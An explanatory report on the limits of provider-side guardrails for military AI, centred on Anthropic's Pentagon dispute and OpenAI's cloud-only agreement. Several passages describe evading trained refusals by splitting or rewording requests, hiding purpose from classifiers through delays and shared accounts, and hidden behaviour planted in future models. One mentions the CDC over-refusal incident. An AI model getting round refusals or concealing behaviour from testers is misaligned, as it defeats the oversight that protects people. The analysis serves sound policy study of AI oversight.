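# Can cloud-deployed safety guardrails constrain how a military uses an AI model's output after delivery?

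## How a hosted model reaches a military user, and where its provider can act

Large language models take in text, and often images, and return text, such as an answer, a summary, a piece of code, or an instruction for another program. The most capable ones run on servers in data centres, and people reach them over a network. In this arrangement, called cloud deployment, requests travel to a server and outputs travel back, and the company that trained the model, the provider, can try to act on that traffic. It can train the model to refuse some requests, screen prompts and outputs, write rules of use into its contracts, and cut a customer off.

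Armed forces are now among the customers. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement of its own with the Pentagon in February 2026. (The US Department of Defense has gone by the name Department of War, or DoW, since September 2025.)

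Once the military receives an output, it decides how to use it. How far a provider's limits affect that use, especially the selection and attack of targets, depends largely on who runs the servers and how much the text of a request reveals about its purpose.

### One request, there and back

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a road junction for an hour, and image-recognition software marks twelve vehicles in the footage. An intelligence analyst wants to know which vehicles most likely belong to a rocket battery that fired that morning, and types a request to rank them.

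The request first goes into a larger military program. The contractor that built the program and fitted the language model into it is called an integrator. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has filled this role for Claude. The program supplements the analyst's sentence with each vehicle's position, heading and speed, the recognition software's estimate of its type, perhaps some reports on the battery, and standing instructions on the form of the answer. It then sends everything to the host, which is whoever operates the servers the model runs on. The host can be the provider, a commercial cloud company or the government.

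The model returns a ranking, with vehicle 7 first and a line of reasons for each position. The integrator's program may display the full list, colour twelve dots on a map, or pass the top three to another program without the reasons. The ranking is then stored in a military database, where a second analyst can check it against radio intercepts. An officer can add vehicle 7 to a list of proposed targets, or send a patrol by another road to avoid it. These steps don't require another request to the model, so they need not produce any traffic that the provider could screen.

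Who hosts the model determines whether the provider has any place on this path. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run it. If the provider hosts the model, the analyst's request passes through the provider's machines, and its staff could in principle record it. If the government runs a copy in its own data centre, the provider may have handed over the file months earlier and had no connection to it since.

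Models for military use often run on classified networks, which carry secret information and admit only vetted people and approved machines. Some of these networks are also air-gapped, meaning that they have no link to any outside network and someone must carry data across on a disk. Others may have guarded links to other networks, but either kind can keep out a provider's staff and monitoring tools. Cloud deployment is possible on both. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that Claude became, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems when Anthropic offered it in late 2024 through a Palantir platform cleared for data up to the "secret" level. A cloud model runs in a data centre rather than where it is used, but the data centre may belong to the customer.

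Edge deployment puts the model on the device that acts, such as a drone or a vehicle, so that it keeps working when the connection fails. Many systems combine edge and cloud processing. The AI news site Transformer reported in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that on drones like those flown in Ukraine, a small image-recognition model on a cheap onboard computer often makes the split-second judgements, while the rest of the processing happens in the cloud.

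### Four kinds of limit

Providers train models to refuse certain requests. The refusal happens when the model computes its reply, and no one has to intervene. The trained behaviour is part of the model file, so it is present wherever the file is copied, including on air-gapped networks. The weakness is that the refusal depends only on the text of the request. A request to rank twelve vehicles reads the same whether the user then sends a missile or a second camera drone.

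A model can therefore be trained to refuse a topic much more easily than a purpose, and a broad refusal also blocks legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The DoW and the cloud companies test each new Claude model before the department uses it operationally, so if a provider trained a model to refuse to rank vehicles, the testers would probably find the refusal and tell the provider before any analyst encountered it.

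A classifier is a separate program that scores prompts or outputs for prohibited content. It can block an exchange before the request reaches the model or before the output leaves the server, or it can scan stored records later and flag some for a person to review. Like a refusal, it relies on text, but it may draw on many exchanges. One ranking of vehicles reveals little, but hundreds a day from the same unit, each followed by a request for coordinates, would suggest targeting. To use such a pattern, the provider needs the host to run the classifier, keep the records and share the scores, which on a closed government network requires the customer's consent. Even then, the records cover only what passes between the user and the model, so they wouldn't show whether an officer studied vehicle 7 for an hour or approved it in three seconds.

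The usage policy, the provider's written rules on permitted uses, binds the customer only through a contract. It sets out in advance what the customer has agreed to avoid and gives the provider grounds for complaint afterward. It is the only one of the four limits whose terms can directly cover downstream use. As of January 2026, Anthropic's policy for DoW work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Ranking the vehicles would presumably count as foreign intelligence analysis. Letting a weapon attack the top three with no human decision would presumably break the policy, even though the model might receive exactly the same text.

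To apply such a rule, the provider has to learn what happened after delivery, and the people who know are in the military and perhaps at the integrator. The contracts may also put the integrator between Anthropic and the analyst, because according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it was the department's platform partners that agreed to this policy.

Withdrawal of service stops future requests. A provider that hosts its own model can close an account at once, but if a cloud company hosts it, that company has to act too. If the government runs its own copy, withdrawal means refusing support and new versions, and the old copy keeps working until the customer removes it. The provider needs only enough information to convince its own management, and a newspaper report may be enough. Withdrawal is a crude step because it ends the translation of documents and the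 ordering of spare parts along with the ranking of vehicles. It also leaves the customer with every output already delivered. It is expensive for the provider as well. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. When the two sides were close to a break in February 2026, Amodei promised to keep Claude available during any handover to another provider, so as not to disrupt military operations, and did not threaten a cut-off.

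### Seeing, stopping and penalising

Whether a provider can see a use, stop it, or penalise the customer afterwards are three separate questions, though much of the public argument treats them as one. A trained refusal on an air-gapped network stops a request that nobody at the provider sees. A monthly file of classifier scores would let the provider see a pattern of requests but not stop any of them. If a journalist reports that a missile hit vehicle 7 after the model ranked it first, the provider learns of the use too late to stop it. It may still be able to penalise the customer if the contract covers the case and management is willing to lose the business.

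The word "see" is also ambiguous, because a provider could see the request, which is text on a server, or the use, which is a decision in a command post. Screening lets the provider see the request at best.

Both sides of the 2026 dispute blurred these questions. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which would be a power to stop them. His under secretary Emil Michael based a similar charge on a meeting of December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. That would have given Anthropic a right to refuse, but not the technical means to enforce a refusal. Amodei called the restrictions "safeguards", a word that usually suggests a technical barrier. The US District Court for the Northern District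 of California found that the restrictions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither read the department's prompts nor shut down a deployed model. The dispute was therefore about a promise and Anthropic's right to complain if the department broke it, and the customer imposed the penalties that followed.

### Where an output could enter an attack

An attack on a target has six steps: find, identify, track, choose, strike and assess. US forces teach a close variant as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A language model can contribute text at nearly every step, but the consequences differ greatly between steps.

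| Step | In the example | What a language model could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The drone films the junction and software marks twelve vehicles | A digest of reports that suggests where to send the drone |
| Identify | The analyst works out which vehicles belong to the battery | The ranking, with reasons |
| Track | Operators keep vehicle 7 in view as it drives off | An instruction to another program to move a second drone |
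| Choose | An officer decides whether to attack, with what weapon, and whether the law allows it | A proposed target list, a comparison of weapons, a draft legal note |
| Strike | A crew or a weapon's own software carries out the attack | Coordinates or code for the weapon's software |
| Assess | Another drone films the result | A draft damage report and advice on a second strike |

In the example, the ranking enters at the identify step and an officer makes the choice. This makes the model and the program around it a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses information or recommends actions, including targets, but leaves the decision to people. How much the person still decides is open to argument. In an interview with Scientific American, Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, pointed to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly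 generate massive target lists for a human operator to approve. He thinks a military that works this way has essentially automated its targeting, even if the system falls outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. An officer who is given vehicle 7 with no reasons and a minute to decide formally makes the choice but contributes little to it.

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, although it may fly and aim on its own. According to Transformer, the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, works this way, with a human picking the target and the drone doing the rest, including the final strike. The US directive on these weapons distinguishes the two classes and prohibits neither.

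In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out that a weapon can move between classes. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. They also object that strict definitions miss advisory systems, which can shape a lethal decision without executing it. They instead propose closer oversight based on how a system behaves. It would apply wherever a system depends on modern AI, with risks such as misidentified targets, and that AI contributes to or advises on the use of lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human supervises. The vehicle ranking would plausibly meet this test, but it would not breach a usage policy against lethal autonomous warfare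 as long as the officer decides.

The requirement for that human decision can be operational or technical. Under operational human control, orders, doctrine and staffing require an officer to approve the attack on vehicle 7, and the military enforces the requirement on itself. Under technical human control, the system's design enforces it. For instance, the fire-control software might release no coordinates until the officer enters a code. In this example, both kinds of check happen after the language model produces its output, either in the command post or in software that the integrator or the weapon's manufacturer wrote. A provider that wants assurance about the check has to get it from the military, the integrator or the manufacturer.

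### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Several of the later cases concern a dispute that began in autumn 2025, when the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that all DoW contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and on February 26 Amodei publicly refused. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the DoW and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a "supply chain risk", a legal label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement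 within hours. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. The government had relied on two statutes, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic went to two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Lin (2026) suspended the measures on March 26, while leaving the department free to change provider, and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on April 8 and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed that request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

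## Claude on classified networks: what Anthropic could see and stop

In Anthropic's lawsuits, both sides gave sworn statements about what the company could do to Claude once the Pentagon had it. According to those statements, and Judge Lin's August 2026 findings based on them, Claude ran in a cloud that Anthropic did not operate.

### How Claude Gov reached the Pentagon

The Pentagon's version of Claude is Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national-security customers. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, the company used feedback from national-security agencies to improve how these models handle classified information, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data.

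The department has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Claude was available for classified use through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Earlier Claude models were also supplied through partners' platforms. Anthropic dates its first work on classified networks to June 2024, and that November it announced a partnership with Palantir to offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud.

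The contracts for the Claude already in service also ran through a partner. Anthropic supplied the model to a contractor, which supplied a system to the military. In a memorandum of March 2, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael referred to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was its first direct one with the department's AI office, and it covered working out possible uses and eventually designing a prototype.

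Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's part in a deployment is to deliver the model to the department or to a prime contractor. He said the cloud companies and the department then test the model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback but neither performs nor supervises this work. The government did not dispute any of this account.

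The arrangement is therefore correctly called "cloud", though readers can't infer Anthropic's powers from that word. The analyst's request to rank twelve vehicles still travels to a data centre, but other organisations run the machines that handle it, on a network that Anthropic cannot enter. The analyst might not notice any difference from a service that Anthropic hosted itself.

Anthropic's close ties to the department and Amazon didn't change this. The department's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allowed Anthropic to support classified projects but didn't connect it to the systems that hold classified information. Amazon's cloud subsidiary owns at least 10 percent of Anthropic's stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the Washington case. That stake gives Anthropic no influence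 over Amazon's servers, though it may give Amazon some influence over Anthropic.

### Which safeguards came along

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, and Claude Gov has only some of them. The comparison below is based on the undisputed facts in the August order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, except for the description of Claude Gov's refusals, which comes from Anthropic's complaint.

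| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which includes refusing some requests | The model refuses less often, for instance when a request concerns classified documents, military operations or threat analysis |
| Monitoring | Software detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervenes | Software records a risk score for prompts, cannot intervene, and keeps the scores where Anthropic cannot read them |
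| Usage policy | The user accepts Anthropic's general restrictions | The department's platform partners accept a shorter list, which still bars lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

The monitoring layer changed the most. On Claude Gov, a request to rank vehicles might get a low score and a request to write attack software a high one, but neither score affects the model's answer. Judge Lin did not say who, if anyone, reads the scores. If someone in the department does, the scores could serve as an internal check, but Anthropic cannot use them to tell whether its customer is following the usage policy.

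She called that policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic has no direct visibility into how the department uses the model. Anthropic might still learn about a use from a partner or a newspaper report, but only if someone else chose to disclose it.

### The claim that Anthropic kept a way in

The government initially claimed the opposite. In his March memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines. He warned that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In a sworn declaration of March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. According to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*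 (2026), government lawyers argued in court that the department did not have to tolerate such a risk to critical military systems.

Michael's fear would have been reasonable if Anthropic had hosted the model, since it could then have closed the account or replaced the model overnight.

Ramasamy answered that the Pentagon's Claude did not work this way. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote ‘kill switch,’" he wrote, and its staff cannot see the department's prompts or log into a department system to modify the model. He also described deployed models as static. The numbers that make up the model do not change with use, so it cannot degrade or drift by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it remotely. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the department has tested and approved it.

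The government soon stopped pressing this claim in the California case. Michael's next declaration, dated March 24, no longer mentioned a shutdown during an operation and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. At summary judgment, when a court decides issues that involve no real factual dispute, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". Judge Lin took this as a concession that the original fear was unfounded. She wrote that the department had misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could readily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked before the designation.

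Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which his declaration helped, and the court accepted his account without a trial because the government did not answer it. The government's failure to answer still matters a good deal, because the department controlled the systems and was in the best position to show that he was wrong. The department also told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it did not claim to have found any.

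The government's remaining argument was "model poisoning", the possibility that Anthropic might hide an unwanted behaviour in a future model before delivering it. The concern has some merit, because testers can try only a sample of all possible prompts and might miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the government offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The department also decides whether and when to install a new version. Poisoning would have to happen before delivery, so it would not give Anthropic control over a model already in use.

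Anthropic took the same position in Washington. In its brief of April 22, 2026, the company said that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks. Newsday reported that the brief was part of a 96-page filing meant partly to answer questions from the appeals court. According to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*, the company said it had no visibility into the deployed technology, no technical ability to control it and no kill switch, and that the Pentagon could test the models beforehand.

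The department's plan for removing Claude fits this account. On March 5, its chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Anthropic could not switch off the copies, so department staff had to find and remove them.

In December 2025, Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help to stop them. Albergotti reported, citing people familiar with the administration, that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called the claim that Amodei had suggested asking permission "patently false", and said that every draft of the contract would have allowed missile defence. Whichever version is right, Claude would have kept running for an officer who did not check with Anthropic, unless its training led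 it to refuse.

### Refusals that travel with the model

Training was the only technical safeguard Anthropic had that could stop anything on a classified network, because trained refusals are part of the model file. What training can stop depends on the information available to the model, as the refusals that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) encountered in 2025 illustrate.

Judge Lin attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, but didn't say whether the model's training or the monitoring software had blocked the prompts. Anthropic worked out a solution with its partners and the government that let the agency use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. During the contract talks, the company told the Pentagon that the issue was "now almost resolved". The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the incident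 as a reason for distrust, but the judge found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had added the limits maliciously or carelessly, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

A public-health scientist and a poisoner could type the same question about a toxin. A model that judges only the question must either help both or refuse both. At the CDC, people outside the conversation had to supply who was asking and why. The targeting case has the same problem, but the risk is that the model helps with a harmful use rather than refuses a legitimate one. Claude Gov will presumably answer the request to rank vehicles, however the ranking is used afterwards.

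When a model wrongly refuses a request, the user complains, and the complaint can reach Anthropic through the customer and the partner. But when a model helps with something the usage policy forbids, the user has what they wanted and no reason to report it. On a network it cannot see, Anthropic will therefore hear mostly about refusals that were too strict. Over several versions, this would tend to make the model more permissive, even if nobody at Anthropic intended that.

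A provider could train a model to refuse requests that describe a forbidden downstream use, such as software that lets a drone choose people and attack them without an operator. An engineer might get around this by asking for the tracking code and the steering code on different days, as ordinary programming tasks, without stating the purpose. Rewording the request or repeating it might also work. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different responses, as Anthropic explained in its complaint. This presumably applies to refusals too, so a user who tries five times may get an answer once. The provider of a hosted model could notice the repeated attempts, but on the Pentagon's network they would at most produce a series of risk scores that Anthropic can't read.

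When Claude works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with other software, its refusals might limit more of what is done with its output. The results of each step come back to Claude and may show that a list it drew up is going to a weapon. An integrator can prevent this by giving Claude only the part of the job it needs. In the vehicle example, Palantir's program could send the ranking to the next program without telling Claude.

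Anthropic's trained refusals hurt its position in the Washington case. The appeals court's majority wrote that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude", and thought the department could reasonably fear further changes of that kind, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, under the statute in that case, training restrictions into the model counted as manipulating its design, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not answer this objection by pointing out that it had no access to deployed models, because the objection concerned what it did before handing them over.

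### A promise that Anthropic could not check

In the California case, Anthropic's lack of access helped it considerably by defeating the charge that the company might switch off Claude in the middle of a battle. But without access, Anthropic also could not monitor or enforce its own usage policy, and it did not claim that it could. It said in its complaint that the policy gives it no special ability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" the government's operations.

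Anthropic would probably reply that a contractual limit still binds a customer who keeps agreements, and that most customers do. Its filings offer some support for this. The department had earlier accepted both restrictions and worked under them. According to the complaint, it raised no concern about them in that time, and Anthropic had received only positive feedback on Claude from its government customers. Anthropic also stressed in its April brief that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. On that view, a department that dislikes a restriction can buy from another supplier instead of breaking the agreement, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move.

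The company also gave the department a practical reason to comply. It said that it had never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the model could not yet do such work responsibly without human oversight. In this respect, the restriction resembles the load limit on a crane. The manufacturer cannot stop anyone from lifting too much, but a sensible operator respects the limit because the crane might fall on the operator's own crew. This reason is weaker for the ban on mass surveillance, because errors there would mostly harm people outside the department.

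The department's behaviour is perhaps the best evidence that the promise had some effect. If the department had meant to ignore the two restrictions, it would have had little reason to spend months trying to remove them. A senior Pentagon official complained to Albergotti that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", which suggests he expected officers to observe the exceptions. But the department may have done so because it objected on principle to a supplier setting conditions, or worried that its contractors would enforce terms they had signed. The same official said the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons.

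The years without complaints are weak evidence that the department kept to the restrictions, because Anthropic would very likely have heard nothing even if an office had quietly broken them. An honest customer could also read the terms differently from the provider. If an officer approves vehicle 7 in three seconds because the software ranked it first, the department may well say that a human made the decision. Anthropic might disagree, but it would first have to know about the case.

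Anthropic had to ask someone who could see a particular use to find out about it. Albergotti reported that after the US operation in Venezuela in January 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role, and that an alarmed Palantir executive told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and before it was designated a supply-chain risk, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael's memorandum nevertheless listed the employee's inquiry among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

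## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement: what checks on prompts and outputs can verify

OpenAI claimed that its agreement with the Pentagon avoided the main weakness in Anthropic's position. On Claude Gov, Anthropic could not read the risk scores that its own monitoring software recorded. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on February 28, the day after the two sides settled, OpenAI said it would run and update its own classifiers on classified networks, which would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

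To verify that a barred use did not happen, OpenAI would need evidence of what the department did with the model's outputs. To verify this independently, it would need evidence other than the department's word.

### The published terms

The post lists three red lines. The department may not use OpenAI's models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons, or automate high-stakes decisions about people, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens. OpenAI says four things protect these lines: the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the "safety stack" (the safeguards around the model), OpenAI staff with security clearances take part in the work, and the contract restricts the department. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need edge deployment, which the agreement excludes.

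OpenAI signed directly with the department, whereas the Claude models already in service had come through a partner's contract. This matters for enforcement because, as Lawfare points out, a company with a direct contract has different leverage from one whose model runs inside a prime contractor's platform.

The contract's clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", but says that the system will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. If department policy let a ship's gun fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a human decision, the red line would bar OpenAI's model from directing the gun, but the clause would not. The word "independently" may narrow the clause further, because the department could say that a model did not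 direct a weapon independently if a person was involved anywhere in the process. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues conclude in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* that the wording leaves room for "flexible and open interpretations" of the red lines.

The next sentence of the contract requires rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. This may only restate existing policy, but the contract would hardly need it if it kept OpenAI's model out of all such systems. The sentence cites the US directive on these weapons, dated January 25, 2023. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so that relaxing them later would not loosen the contract's limits. In the published excerpt, however, the date appears only in the testing requirement, and the sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

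On March 2 the two sides added language stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department understands this to rule out deliberate tracking, including with personal data it buys from companies. OpenAI also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The published additions don't change the weapons clause.

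Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, objects to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". US Special Operations Command once bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of them were Americans, he calculates, the military collected sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. The wording also makes screening harder, because a request to sort location records may not show whether the user meant to follow Americans or merely expected some to be in the data. Laperruque also asks whether an excluded intelligence agency could have another office in the department run a task for it. OpenAI's records would then presumably show the other office's account.

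Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accused his employer of accepting "all lawful purposes" and adding "window dressing", Fortune (2026) reported. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* is similarly critical of the published language and expresses doubt that any contract could have prevented misuse without congressional oversight. If these critics are right about the contract, OpenAI's red lines depend even more on its technical checks.

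### What remains secret

OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army who now leads the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that OpenAI released contract language when it helped the company but would not release the provision on intelligence agencies. He told NBC News that he had "reluctantly" concluded that no such provision existed, according to the San Antonio Observer. The evidence doesn't establish that, since a company can have other reasons to withhold a clause. But OpenAI's post says only that the department "affirmed" the exclusion of intelligence agencies, which could describe an assurance outside the contract.

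The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. They include a February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract that has a section called "System Oversight". It might explain what OpenAI can monitor, but the government blacked out all of it. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

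The public therefore doesn't know which records OpenAI's staff can read on a classified network, how soon they can read them, or whether the classifiers there can block an output or only record it. OpenAI's post also doesn't name the host. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models* noted that, when the deal was announced, OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. The phrase "a safety stack that we run" could mean that OpenAI employees operate the classifiers on the network and read the results, or that OpenAI writes the classifiers and someone else installs them. The second arrangement would leave OpenAI closer to Anthropic's position.

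The same lawsuit produced a dispute over trained refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract version, labelled P00003, that asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of a version with that label. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording, that the department removed it, and that The Intercept received an early draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that The Intercept's copy was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the public can't check it without the final text. Even by OpenAI's account, though, the department proposed the wording, so it wanted fewer refusals from the safeguards that OpenAI presents as protection against the department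 itself.

The deployment grew in May 2026, when the department signed agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies for its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry classified information, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026). The announcement gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* presumes that the other seven accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. It also quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei, a competitor, called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater". In September, OpenAI's spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

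### Why identical exchanges get identical verdicts

Even if OpenAI can read every exchange as it happens, a classifier cannot distinguish a permitted use from a barred one when both follow from the same prompt and output. A classifier is a function *f*(*x*, *y*) that takes a prompt *x* and an output *y* and returns a result, such as "allow", "block" or a risk score. The same inputs always give the same result, and what the customer later does with the output is not an input, because it happens after delivery. Blocking the barred use therefore also means blocking the permitted one.

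In an invented example, a military program sends 1,000 identical requests in a month, each asking for the coordinates of the vehicles at a road junction, ranked by how likely each vehicle is to belong to a rocket battery. The model returns the same list each time. In 970 cases, people use the list to point a camera, plan a patrol or propose a target to an officer. In the other 30, software passes the first set of coordinates to an automatic firing system, which attacks without a human decision. In this example, department policy requires a human decision for this weapon, so the 30 cases break both the contract and the red line.

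| Rule for the classifier | Barred uses stopped, out of 30 | Permitted uses blocked, out of 970 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow every request | 0 | 0 |
| Block every request | 30 | 970 |
| Block half of them at random | about 15 | about 485 |

No classifier that reads only these 1,000 exchanges can separate the 30 barred uses from the 970 permitted ones, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do so. A larger classifier or more training examples would not help, and a person reading the same transcripts would have the same difficulty. Allowing every request misses all 30 barred uses, and blocking every request stops all 970 permitted ones. Blocking at random stops some barred uses, but on average 97 percent of the requests it blocks are permitted.

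Real requests concern different places and vehicles, people word them differently, and a model's output is partly random. These differences help a classifier distinguish one use from another only if they are related to the use. If requests from the firing system and the analysts concern the same sorts of places and use the same sorts of words, sorting them by location won't show which lists led to an attack.

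Verification is harder than blocking in one respect. A provider that blocks too much knows that the blocked outputs never reached the customer, but to confirm that nobody crossed a red line, it has to rule out barred uses of the outputs it allowed. The 1,000 transcripts would look the same whether the firing system had received none of the lists, 30 of them or all of them, so OpenAI could not tell from a month without an alert which of these had happened.

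OpenAI's claim is more reasonable for violations that are visible in the text. If someone asks the model to score a city's residents for political loyalty, or to write software that lets a drone attack people without an operator, a classifier can detect the violation from the content of the request. But many military targeting requests have both legitimate and barred uses, and the contract's conditions make the classifier's task harder. It would need information about which weapon receives the output, what the department's policy requires for that weapon, and whether a person made the decision.

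### When other information reveals the use

The argument depends on the classifier receiving only the text of one request and its answer. The company running the service may also receive the system prompt, the standing instructions in which the integrator might tell the model to return coordinates in a fire-control computer's format and leave out any request for confirmation. It may also see which other programs the model can call, when each request arrives, and what the same account has asked before.

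Timing alone could change the result in the example. Suppose that 24 of the 30 requests from the firing system arrive exactly two seconds after the previous one, day and night, because a machine sends them, and that 12 of the 970 permitted requests follow the same rhythm because they come from a map that refreshes itself. A classifier that flags this rhythm would pick out 36 requests, two thirds of them barred. It would miss the other 6 barred requests, and someone would still have to find out what the flagged requests were for, but they would have 36 to ask about instead of 1,000.

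Both results follow from a general rule. The total variation distance measures how much two groups differ, from 0 when they look exactly alike to 1 when they never overlap. The share of barred exchanges that a classifier blocks can exceed the share of permitted exchanges it blocks by at most the distance between the two groups in the information available to the classifier. For identical exchanges the distance is 0, so the classifier must block both groups at the same rate. With the timing information, it blocks 80 percent of the barred requests and about 1 percent of the permitted ones, a gap of about 79 percentage points. A provider can therefore improve its checks by getting information that differs between the two groups, as well as by building a better classifier.

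The customer controls much of this information. An integrator writes the standing instructions and can leave out the purpose. It can also send every request through one shared account, which mixes the histories of hundreds of users, or delay each request by a random number of seconds. A security officer might insist on such measures so that requests reveal as little as possible about a classified operation, without intending to deceive anyone.

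The provider has its best opportunity to stop an attack from the cloud when the model itself operates the weapon's software. A language model working as an agent returns a structured message that names a program and the settings to use, and the customer's software then carries out the instruction. That message is an output, so it has to pass through the model's service before it reaches the weapon. If OpenAI's safeguards run there and can block outputs, they can detect a call to the firing system and withhold it, so that the weapon receives no command from the model.

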